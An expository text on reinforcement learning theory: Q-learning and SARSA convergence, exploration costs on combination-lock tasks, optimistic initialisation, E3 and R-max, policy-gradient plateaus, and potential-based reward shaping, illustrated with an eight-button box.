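A learner updates each estimate in its table using other estimates from the same table, all of which may be wrong. A proof of convergence therefore has to show that the errors shrink.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the worst entry in the table is wrong by 10. An update moves Q(s, a) toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, b). The reward r is correct on average. The learner's estimate of the best value in the next state is wrong by at most 10, and multiplying by γ reduces this error to at most 9. So on average every target is within 9 of the correct value. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, all the entries are within about 9 as well. The targets are then within about 8.1, and so on. After 44 such rounds the worst error is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99 the same improvement takes 459 rounds.

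The discount factor supplies a contraction, an operation that shrinks all errors by a fixed factor. Endless exploration ensures that no entry is left out, and the step sizes average away the noise in individual rewards and transitions. Tsitsiklis used this argument in 1994 to prove that Q-learning converges, treating it as a case of stochastic approximation, the general theory of solving equations from noisy measurements.

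Watkins and Dayan's own proof is quite different and uses an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state from one step of the learner's experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top and the learner's initial guesses on the bottom card. To take an action in a state, a player discards cards from the top until one matches that state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size the learner used at that step. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial guess and stops.

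The Q-learning formula computes exactly the best achievable return in this card game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real task. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so only a limited number of moves matter. A player who starts at the top of a tall enough deck will almost certainly make those moves before getting near the bottom. The best returns in the game therefore approach the best returns in the task.

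### Learning from the actions actually taken

Q-learning's target uses the best action in the next state, even if the learner then does something else. It can therefore learn the correct values while pressing buttons at random forever. A related method called SARSA uses the value of the action that the learner really takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$$

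SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. Because the next action, a′, may be an exploratory mistake, SARSA learns the value of its current behaviour, including such mistakes. It can only learn the value of optimal behaviour if the rate of these mistakes approaches zero.

Singh and colleagues proved in 2000 that SARSA converges to the correct values and the best policy if its exploration meets two conditions. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its probability of choosing anything but the highest-valued action must fall to zero. They call such exploration *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*, or GLIE. The proof reuses the contraction argument, which applies because SARSA's target equals Q-learning's target plus an error due to exploration, and that error vanishes under GLIE.

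The two conditions are in tension, but Singh and colleagues show that a learner can satisfy both by choosing a random action with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. These probabilities fall to zero but add up to infinity, so the random choices never stop. However, they become too rare for the method to be practical. With c = 0.5, a learner makes an average of about seven random choices in its first million visits to a state. If the state has eight buttons, the learner randomly chooses any particular one less than once on average.

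SARSA can still converge if exploration never fades. Singh and colleagues considered learners that rank the actions and choose among them with a fixed probability for each rank. The values then converge to those of the best policy that uses those probabilities. They call this approach "somewhat self-contradictory" because the learner keeps exploring while its step sizes shrink to zero, so it eventually can't learn from what it finds.

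### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem holds for any bounded reward, including one that arrives once in a trillion attempts or one that, like the faulty wire, reinforces the wrong behaviour.

If every step gives a reward of 1 regardless of the action, and γ = 0.9, every entry in the Q-learner's table converges to 10. This is correct, since no action is better than any other. Reward-inaction nevertheless develops a firm preference under the same reward. The Q-learner must still choose an action, and the theorem doesn't specify which. When several actions tie for best, tiny fluctuations in the estimates determine which one ranks highest, so the choice may keep changing even though the values converge.

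The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it requires every entry in the table to be visited infinitely often. The table for the eight-button box has about 19 million entries, of which only eight have a correct value above zero.

Even a learner that stores no values can converge. In *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015) studied one that remembers only a preferred action for each state and which states it has visited since its last reward. When it returns to one of those states, it picks a new action at random and makes that its preference. They proved that its policy eventually stops changing on any task where, from every state, some choice of actions is certain to lead to a reward without revisiting a state. Their proof also requires that all the options be tried infinitely often. The learner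 finds a route to the reward, though not necessarily a short one.

### How step sizes affect speed

Q-learning can converge very slowly when the discount factor, γ, is close to 1 and the step size is 1/t, a natural choice because it gives the ordinary average of everything the learner has seen. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that the convergence time with these steps can grow exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With steps of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, it grows only polynomially.

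The smallest possible task shows why. Suppose there is one state, one action and no reward, so that the correct value is 0, and the learner starts with an estimate of 1. Each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (1 − γ)α. The number of updates needed to halve the estimate is:

| Discount factor | Steps of 1/t | Steps of 1/t^0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 530 | 23 |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ | about 4,300 |

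Q-learning's targets depend on its own earlier estimates, which are inaccurate at first. Steps of 1/t produce an ordinary average, which works well for measurements of a fixed quantity but here gives the early targets as much weight as recent ones. Steps that shrink more slowly reduce the weight of the early targets over time.

Researchers are still studying how to choose the step size. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, note that constant steps leave a lasting bias and that polynomially shrinking ones can be prohibitively slow. They analyse a schedule that had already performed well in practice, in which the step size falls linearly to zero over a training run of fixed length. The steps in such a schedule have a finite sum, so the classical guarantee no longer applies, but the result at a known stopping time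 is better.

### Losing the guarantee without a table

All these proofs require a separate table entry for every state and action. Chess and similar tasks have too many states for that, so practical learners use *function approximation*, which computes values from a formula with a limited number of adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Because states share weights, an update for one state changes the values of others. Watkins and Dayan warned in their 1992 paper that Q-learning may not converge correctly in this case, and Singh and colleagues also restricted their SARSA results to tables.

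Learning can diverge even when the value estimates depend on a single weight, w. Suppose the estimated value of state 1 is w and that of state 2 is 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 ends the attempt, and there is never any reward, so the correct weight is w = 0. Suppose also that w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is higher than its estimate of w, so the update raises w by 9.8%. This also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target for state 1. After 100 updates of state 1 alone, w is above 11,000.

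An update of state 2 lowers w by 40%. If the learner updates both states equally often, w shrinks to zero, the correct value. If it updates state 2 only once for every hundred updates of state 1, w grows without limit, even though the learner visits both states infinitely often. Infinitely many visits to each state are enough when the values are stored in a table, however uneven the visits, but the proportions also matter when states share weights. The contraction argument no longer works with shared weights because correcting one value can make another worse.

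Researchers long believed that a learner that gathers its own experience could diverge in the same way if it used Q-learning with a linear formula, in which values are weighted sums of features of the situation. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, credit Sean Meyn with proving in 2024 that the weights eventually stay within a bounded region, and they add a rate at which the weights get there. They did not have to modify the algorithm or assume that the learner already behaves nearly optimally. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for tables, because the weights may keep moving inside the region, and the region may contain bad policies as well as good ones. It also covers only linear formulas, which excludes neural networks.

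## Rare rewards and fixed orders: why learning time can explode

Q-learning with a table of action values is guaranteed to converge eventually, but how long it takes can depend on a single detail of the task. In three versions of the eight-button box, the learner presses at random and gets food once it has pressed all eight buttons. The versions differ only in their rule about the order of presses.

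### Three rules for the same box

If any order will do, the first press always counts. Once the learner has found k of the buttons, its next press hits a new one with probability (8 − k)/8, so the next new button takes 8/(8 − k) presses on average. The total is

$$\frac{8}{8}+\frac{8}{7}+\frac{8}{6}+\dots+\frac{8}{1}\approx 21.7$$

If the order is fixed but a wrong press has no effect, only one button counts at each stage. Finding it takes eight presses on average, so the eight stages take 64.

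Now suppose that a wrong press sends the learner back to the beginning. Let E_k be the average number of presses needed to get the first k right. The learner first has to get k − 1 right and then press once more, and seven times out of eight that press is wrong and it starts over:

$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac{7}{8}E_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k = 8\,(E_{k-1}+1)$$

With E₀ = 0 this gives 8, 72, 584, 4,680 and so on, up to E₈ = 19,173,960. At one press per second, the three boxes take 22 seconds, about a minute, and 222 days. (The wrong press itself never counts as the first press of the new attempt here. If it could, the average would be 16,777,216.)

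Requiring an order only triples the time. Losing all progress after a mistake multiplies it by another 300,000. Undoing only the latest correct press after each mistake doesn't help much. The average is still about 9 million presses, because seven of the eight possible presses at each step set the learner back.

| Rule | 8 buttons | 20 buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 22 | 72 |
| Fixed order, mistakes have no effect | 64 | 400 |
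| Fixed order, a mistake undoes one step | 9.0 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Fixed order, a mistake undoes everything | 19.2 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

All four boxes pay only at the very end, so the lateness of the reward cannot explain the difference between them.

Researchers call a task like the last one a *combination lock*, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons in the 1990s. In a harsher version, described in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a wrong action puts the learner on a side track that it cannot leave until the next attempt. The original eight-button box is like this, since the learner has to finish all eight presses even if the first was wrong. The learner needs the same 16.8 million attempts as with the restarting box, but they take 134 million presses.

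### The random walk to the first reward

These figures are for a learner that presses at random. *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) showed that a standard Q-learner starts out no better. Whitehead's learner starts with every action value at zero, and it gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal state and nothing anywhere else. As in the eight-button box, the values stay at zero until the first success, so the learner picks among tied actions at random. It therefore takes as long to get its first reward as a random walk takes to reach the goal.

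To calculate this time, Whitehead assumed a very regular task. The learner can undo every action, no state is more than k steps from the goal, and every state inside that limit has the same number of actions leading toward the goal, away from it, and neither. Only the distance to the goal then matters. Suppose that every step changes the distance, with probability P₊ of leading away and P₋ = 1 − P₊ of leading closer. Let t_j be the average time to get one step closer from distance j. The learner takes one step, and if it goes the wrong way, it first has to come back from distance j + 1 and then try again:

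$$t_j = 1 + P_+\,(t_{j+1}+t_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_j = \frac{1}{P_-}+\frac{P_+}{P_-}\,t_{j+1}$$

If P₊ is above one half, P₊/P₋ is above 1, and each extra layer of states behind the learner multiplies the search time by roughly this ratio, so the search time grows exponentially in k. If P₊ is exactly one half, the search time grows only linearly.

Whitehead plotted the case of a learner that starts ten steps from the goal. The formula gives these average numbers of steps:

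| Chance that a step leads away | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 310 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 0.51 | about 440 | about 2,600 | about 22,500 |
| 0.55 | about 2,500 | about 1.1 million | about 25 billion |

The goal is ten steps away in every cell of this table, so the extra time comes from wandering through a larger region behind the starting point. A 55-to-45 bias away from the goal is enough to make the search hopeless.

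Whitehead expected such a bias in many real tasks. A robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly do something useless or something it later has to undo, because an engine has to be assembled in a fairly strict order. Engine assembly isn't regular in the way the theorem requires, and Whitehead offered it only as a rough approximation. The eight-button box in which a mistake undoes one step fits the theorem much better, with P₊ = 7/8 and a ratio of 7.

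Other tasks are much easier for a random learner. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of tasks that limit how much experience Q-learning needs when it explores purely at random. It relates these properties to standard benchmarks, partly to explain why such simple exploration had often worked. Whitehead's formula also includes a favourable case, in which P₊ is below one half and the random walk drifts toward the goal.

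### What an occasional critic changes

Whitehead was mainly interested in how other agents could shorten the search. One proposal was a critic that watches the learner and sometimes comments on its latest action, giving a positive signal if the action was the best one and a negative signal otherwise. The learner keeps a running average of these comments in a separate table and adds it to the action values when it chooses an action.

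With such a critic, Whitehead proved, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. The limit is also inversely proportional to how often the critic comments. A critic that comments on 1% of steps therefore gives a limit ten times higher than one that comments on 10%, but either way the exponential growth is gone. The critic must know the right action, of course, so somebody has to have solved the task already. (Rewards for progress, which a designer can often compute without a full solution, work on a similar principle.)

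The comment also comes slightly late, after the learner has moved to another state. If the learner can undo a bad action as soon as it receives the comment, the size of the task no longer matters. In the box where a mistake undoes one step, the learner repairs it by repeating the previous correct press, so each mistake uses two presses, the wrong one and the repeat. If every press receives a comment, Whitehead's formula gives a limit of 120 presses for the whole sequence, compared with 9 million for random pressing.

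Whitehead also considered beginners who learn by watching each other. At best, the learning time falls in proportion to the number of learners, which does little to offset exponential growth. With a ratio of 7, offsetting one additional layer of states would take about seven times as many learners. Watching an expert works far better, and Whitehead proved that it can make the learning time proportional to the length of the best solution.

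### Charging for steps instead of paying for success

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learner did not need help, because the exponential search time came from how Whitehead had defined the reward. Whitehead gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Koenig and Simmons gave a reward of −1 for every action and ended the task at the goal. The quickest route is the best policy under both rewards in a deterministic task, but the second reward reduces the worst-case search time from exponential to polynomial.

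A step penalty gives the learner information before its first success. All action values start at zero. When the learner tries an action, that action's value drops to −1 or lower, while the values of untried actions stay at zero. A learner that always takes the highest-valued action therefore tends to choose the actions it has tried least, even without random exploration.

A lock with two buttons and a three-press sequence can show this. A wrong press sends the learner back to the start, and γ and the step size are both 1. The learner is unlucky and presses the wrong button whenever the two have equal estimated values.

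| Press | Correct so far | Value of wrong button | Value of right button | Button pressed | Its new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | right | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | wrong | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −1 | right | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 | right | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | wrong | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | −1 | right | −2 |
| 9 | 1 | −2 | −1 | right | −1 |
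| 10 | 2 | −2 | 0 | right | −1 |

The third press takes the learner back to the start, where the best available value is already −1, so the wrong button's value becomes −1 − 1 = −2. The learner has found out that this press is bad without having seen any food.

Ten presses is not much better than the average of 14 for random pressing, but the gap widens quickly as the lock gets bigger. In the eight-button lock, a learner with a step penalty finds the food within 548 presses, no matter how ties are broken. The correct values are −8, −7, … , −1 for the eight right presses and −9 for each of the 56 wrong ones, which add up to −540. The estimates start at 0 and can't fall below the correct values, so their total can fall by at most 540, and on balance each press lowers it by 1. The other 8 presses allow for wrong presses at the very start, which leave the learner where it is. For twenty buttons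 the limit is 8,210 presses, compared with an average of about 10²⁶ for random pressing.

These limits apply only when the learner can see how far it has got. In the restarting box, a mistake shows up at once because it sends the learner back to the start. The original box gives no sign of an error until the eighth press, so the state has to be the whole list of presses so far, and there are about 2.4 million such lists. A search time that is polynomial in the number of states can still grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, because the number of states does. The best any method can do in that box is avoid repeating a sequence, which halves the average to 8.4 million attempts.

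Koenig and Simmons proved a worst case proportional to n³ for a task with n states. Their companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), explains why. There can be about n² actions to test, and after testing one the learner may have to pass through about n familiar states to reach the next. Koenig and Simmons also constructed a chain on which every method that starts with no knowledge can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. So no such method can improve on Q-learning's worst case by more than a constant factor.

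Remembering a map of the task can still save many steps. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that tests actions in the same order but takes the shortest known route to each one needs at most 3,974. In the eight-button lock, going straight back to the nearest untried button lowers the limit from 548 presses to 260.

### Starting with high hopes

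Koenig and Simmons's longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), notes that changing the starting values can work just as well as changing the reward. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, give a simple rule that covers both cases. Suppose each ordinary step brings a reward r. A learner that never reached the goal would eventually value every action at r/(1 − γ). Call this value Q∞, and let Q₀ be the value the learner starts with. The first update of an action that leads to another unvisited state changes its value to

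$$Q_0 + \alpha(1-\gamma)\,(Q_\infty - Q_0)$$

If Q₀ is above Q∞, trying an action lowers its value, so the learner tries something new. If the two are equal, the value doesn't change and the learner wanders at random. If Q₀ is below Q∞, trying an action raises its value, so the learner keeps returning to what it has already tried.

With γ = 0.9 and a step penalty of 1, Q∞ is −10, so a starting value of 0 is optimistic. With a reward only at the goal, Q∞ is 0, and a learner that starts at 0 follows Whitehead's random walk. Raising the starting value to 0.1 would restore systematic exploration without any penalty. But a bonus of 0.1 for every step raises Q∞ to 1, so a learner that starts at 0 keeps returning to places it already knows.

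Matignon and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a 20-by-20 maze, where each move went in the intended direction only 60% of the time or a little more. Optimistic learners found the cheese sooner in the first trials, but they kept exploring afterward and so took more steps than the others in later trials. Pessimistic learners took so long that Matignon and colleagues reported no results for them.

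### When chance is involved

Koenig and Simmons's results are for tasks where each action always has the same effect. Optimism is less reliable when chance affects outcomes, as Lim and DeJong explain in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005). A few unlucky outcomes can push the estimate for the best action below its correct value, and a learner that always takes the highest-valued action may then never try it again. Lim and DeJong proved that with optimistic starting values and a small enough constant step size, there is a high probability after any given update that every estimate is no more than a chosen margin below its correct value. This gives a reason to expect that the learner won't wrongly rule out the best action, but it doesn't prove that learning is fast.

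Their experiments compared starting values on a line of states with a goal at each end. The better goal gave a reward of 10, but the learner could approach it only by taking one particular action every time, and that action failed 20% of the time and sent the learner back to the start. Any other action led fairly reliably toward a goal with a reward of 1. Learners with pessimistic starting values quickly settled on the worse goal, even though they still chose a random action 10% of the time, and they did worse than a learner that always acted at random. Learners with optimistic starting values did not settle on the worse goal, and their advantage grew exponentially with the length of the line.

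Occasional random actions do little to break such a habit. Suppose a learner has come to prefer a wrong button at every stage of the eight-button lock, perhaps because that button gives a crumb of food. With ε = 0.1, it presses a random button 10% of the time, and one in eight of those presses is correct, so its chance of a correct press at each stage is 0.0125. The chance of eight in a row is 0.0125⁸, or about 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁵, which is a hundred million times lower than for a learner with no habits.

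*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that this kind of exploration is only inefficient when each attempt involves a single choice, but on a combination lock the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves a similar lower limit on learning time for specially constructed tasks with any number of actions.

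### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that an algorithm can be sure to learn quickly in tasks that involve chance. Their algorithm, E3 (for "explicit explore or exploit"), keeps statistics on where each action leads and the reward it brings. In an unfamiliar state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough for these statistics to be reliable, it marks that state as known.

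When E3 reaches a known state, it makes two plans using only the known states, one to collect as much reward as possible and one to leave the known region. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of them must be worthwhile. If the best policy earns its reward inside the known region, the learner can copy it. If it earns its reward elsewhere, it must have a reasonable chance of leaving the region, and the learner can copy that too. Each escape adds to the statistics on an unknown state, and because the number of states is limited, the learner can't keep escaping for long.

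*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified this to a single plan. The algorithm assumes that every action it has not tried often enough leads to an imaginary state where every step gives the highest possible reward. It then follows the best plan under this assumption. Either the plan earns close to the maximum achievable reward, or it leads the learner to try an unfamiliar action and learn something new. Many earlier programs had used some form of optimism because it worked well, but R-max came with a proof that it does.

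With high probability, both algorithms come within a chosen margin of the best achievable return in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the time over which policies are compared. Kearns and Singh explain that the bound has to depend on this time because, if even the best policy needs a million steps to reach its reward, no learner can be expected to reach it in fewer. The same limit applies to Lim and DeJong's tasks, where chance failures can make the trip to the goal exponentially long even under the best policy.

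A polynomial bound on learning time can still be very large. R-max counts an action in a given state as familiar after roughly (4NTR/ε)³ trials, where N is the number of states, T the time over which it compares policies, R the largest reward and ε the allowed error. For N = 8, T = 8, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 17 billion trials of each action in each state. In a deterministic task, one trial of each would be enough. Lim and DeJong found that, on one family of tasks with at most ten states, E3 needed many orders of magnitude more steps than a Q-learner that acted at random.

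Later researchers reduced the amount of experience needed. According to the timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, by 2006 Alexander Strehl and colleagues had a method for which the experience needed grew only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. This is less than it takes to write down a full model of the task, so a learner can explore efficiently without knowing exactly where each action leads.

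### Policy gradients on a chain

These remedies all rely on action values or a model. The policy gradient uses neither, and it gets stuck for a different reason. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) studied a chain of H + 2 states where the learner always starts at one end and the reward is at the other. They proved that the gradient can be vanishingly small at a policy that is far from optimal. This holds for the exact gradient, so sampling error isn't the cause.

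The eight-button lock shows why. Suppose an attempt ends at the first mistake. The expected reward is the probability of getting all eight presses right, which is 1/8⁸ for a beginner pressing at random. Making the first press slightly more likely to be right barely changes this, because at least one of the other seven will almost certainly be wrong. For a softmax policy, the gradient with respect to each correct button's score is 1/8⁸ × 7/8, or about 5 in 100 million.

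If the learner follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1, it needs about 2.5 million updates before each press is right half the time. It then needs fewer than 200 more to get each press right 90% of the time. A graph of this learner's reward would be flat for more than 99.9% of the run and then rise sharply.

On the chain, the gradient is tiny from the start, so a program that stops learning when the gradient is tiny would stop at the first update. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any method that searches for a policy with a small gradient would likewise return its initial policy. That policy has converged only in the sense that it has practically stopped changing.

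In practice the learner has to estimate the gradient from its attempts, and the estimate is exactly zero until one of them succeeds. *Curious Explorer* (2021) tests exploration methods on a chain where one of the four actions moves the learner a step forward and the other three move it a step back. If the backward actions have no effect at the start, a learner acting at random needs an average of about 700 steps to reach the end of a chain of length 5, about 177,000 for length 10 and about 10 billion for length 20.

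Learning is slow on Agarwal and colleagues' chain partly because every attempt begins at the same end. If attempts began all along the chain, they would often start near the reward. But Li and colleagues proved that learning can be extremely slow even on tasks whose starting states are spread widely enough to avoid this problem. Changing the objective can help more. *MADE* (2021) compares several versions of the policy gradient on the same chain. Two of them add a bonus for keeping the policy random, and other researchers had proved that with such a bonus the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. Learning was faster with *MADE*'s own bonus, which rewards visiting parts of the task that earlier policies had neglected, than with the ordinary randomness bonus.

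### A small target or a late reward?

In all these locks, the reward is both hard to hit and late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, tried to find out which of the two does the damage, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. A learner moves through a space with D dimensions for M time steps, each of length Δt. It chooses a velocity u_t at every step and ends up at the point x = Σ u_tΔt. Its return is

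$$G = \frac{g}{(2\pi w^2)^{D/2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-f|^2}{2w^2}\right) - \frac{c}{2}\sum_t |u_t|^2\,\Delta t$$

The first term is a reward for finishing near the target f, where g sets the size of the reward and w is the width of the target. This reward is negligible when the final point is more than a few w from the target. The second term is a small penalty for effort. Learning follows the average REINFORCE update, with a fixed amount of random variation in the velocities.

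Let E be the squared distance between the target and the learner's average endpoint, measured in units of the target's effective size. This size includes the learner's own random variation, since a learner that scatters its attempts widely hits a small target more often. If the effort charge is negligible, the error changes as

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = -K\,E\,e^{-E/2}$$

where τ is training time and K is a constant for a given target. When E is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the error shrinks at a steady percentage rate. When E is large, that factor is tiny and almost nothing happens. Starting from a large error E₀, learning takes about

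$$\frac{2}{K}\cdot\frac{e^{E_0/2}}{E_0}$$

A learner that starts six target-sizes away therefore needs over 100,000 times as long as one that starts three away. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't depend on M, the number of time steps, as long as the initial spread of endpoints is the same for every M. The late reward causes only a second, milder delay. The learner first learns to reach the target, then gradually straightens its route to save effort. This second phase still converges exponentially fast.

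Vastola and Rajan also show how to avoid this explosion. If the learner's random variation is always about as large as its remaining distance from the target, learning time grows only with the cube of the starting distance, so starting twice as far away takes about eight times as long. But the ideal variation lies along the line to the target, and a learner that had never hit the target would not know that direction. Learning time also remains exponential in the number of dimensions. More usefully, variation can increase by itself when the target moves between attempts and the learner sees cues to its position. The learner's response to the cues can at first become less accurate, which scatters its endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often.

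This may not fully carry over to a fixed-order task, because in the model only the sum of the actions affects whether the learner hits the target. The learner can make the same moves in any order, and a later move can make up for an earlier mistake. With the eight-button lock, the learner must press the buttons in a set order, and later presses can't make up for a wrong one.

If the buttons are numbered 1 to 8 and the box gives a reward whenever eight presses add up to 36, about 6% of random attempts succeed. With 32 presses that must add up to 144, about 3% succeed, so making the sequence four times as long only halves the chance. Extending the fixed-order sequence in the same way would divide the chance by 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹. The adding box can also be hard, but for the reason Vastola and Rajan give, which is that the required total is far from where random presses usually land. If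 the eight presses have to add up to 8, for example, every one must be a 1, and the chance is again 1 in 16.8 million.

The number of presses in the lock probably corresponds more closely to the number of dimensions in their model. Each press has to be right separately, as does each coordinate of the endpoint, and in both cases learning time grows exponentially with how many there are. On this reading, a long sequence is harmless only if its steps can compensate for each other. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that the model covers all environments. Among other simplifications, the learner's actions don't affect what happens next in the task, whereas in a lock they do.

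One part of the result does hold for the lock. In the restarting box with food as the only reward, a Q-learner that breaks ties at random needs 19.2 million presses on average to find the food, and then about 2.7 million more to pass the value back from the last press to the first. If mistakes have no effect, it needs 64 and about 250. Passing credit back through eight steps takes many presses only in the box that keeps sending the learner back to the start, and even there it takes far fewer than finding the first reward.

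## Adding rewards for progress without changing the goal, 1998 to the present

Suppose the eight-button lock clicks after each correct press, and a wrong press still sends the learner back to the start. A learner that remembers which buttons have failed at each position can now find the sequence one position at a time.

The right button is equally likely to be the first or the eighth one the learner tries, so it makes (0 + 1 + … + 7)/8 = 3.5 wrong presses at each position on average. A mistake at position k uses up k presses: the wrong one, and the k − 1 correct ones that led up to it and have to be repeated. With one complete run of eight presses at the end, the total is

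$$3.5\,(1+2+\dots+8)+8 = 134$$

Random pressing takes 19.2 million presses. In this version of the box, the restart already reveals each mistake, so a systematic learner could succeed within 260 presses without any clicks. The click helps more in the original box, where the learner must finish all eight presses before trying again. With clicks, it needs an average of 28 failed attempts and one success there, instead of 16.8 million attempts.

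This learner treats the click as information. Q-learning and policy gradients respond to reward, so the designer has to attach a reward to the click for them to use it. Adding rewards for progress to the reward for the final result is called *reward shaping*, after the animal trainers' method.

With the obvious choice of a reward of 1 for every click, the same as for the food, the best policy never opens the box if the attempt ends when the food arrives and γ is 0.9. Opening the box is worth about 6.2, while repeating seven correct presses and a deliberate mistake forever is worth about 9.2.

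### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. The learner had to stay upright and ride to a goal. It could learn to balance from only a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that this took about 500 falls on average.

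To get the bicycle to the goal, they rewarded the learner for driving toward it and did not penalize it for driving away. In their first experiments, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward for the half of each circle when it was heading roughly toward the goal and received no penalty for the other half.

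Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The learner receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every move. If each move toward the goal adds a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, a learner that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by finishing. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

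A designer can often fix such a case by making the bonus smaller or the final reward larger, but the right balance varies by task.

### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such balancing. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

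$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Apart from the discount, F is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward does not change which policies are best, even if the potential is a very bad guess.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. For three steps, with each reward discounted as usual, the sum is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

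Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For a path of T steps, the return therefore changes from G to

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner's actions have no effect on Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the starting state. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the term with Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state then shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

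In Klassen's row of four positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but a step back now subtracts 3. A step forward and back therefore leaves the learner with only the regular penalty for each of the two steps.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward, which can be false when rewards are discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the learner stays forever in a state with a potential of −10, it collects 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. But any other endless path from that state also collects a total of 10, so staying there brings no advantage.

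### A good potential for the box

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each state. In the box with γ = 0.9, a learner with k correct presses behind it is 7 − k presses away from the one that delivers the food, so this return is 0.9 raised to the power 7 − k. The extra rewards are then:

| Correct presses so far | Potential | Extra reward for a correct press | Extra reward for a wrong press |
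|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.478 | 0 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.226 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −0.570 |

If the potential after the food is taken as zero, the −1 in the last row cancels the 1 that the learner gets for the food. Every correct press now brings a total reward of 0 and every mistake brings less, so the learner no longer has to look ahead. If its action values start at zero, the values of mistakes drop below zero and it doesn't repeat them. It finds the food within 260 presses, or after 134 on average if it breaks ties in favour of buttons that have already worked. The designer can compute this potential without knowing the combination, because the clicks show how many presses have been correct.

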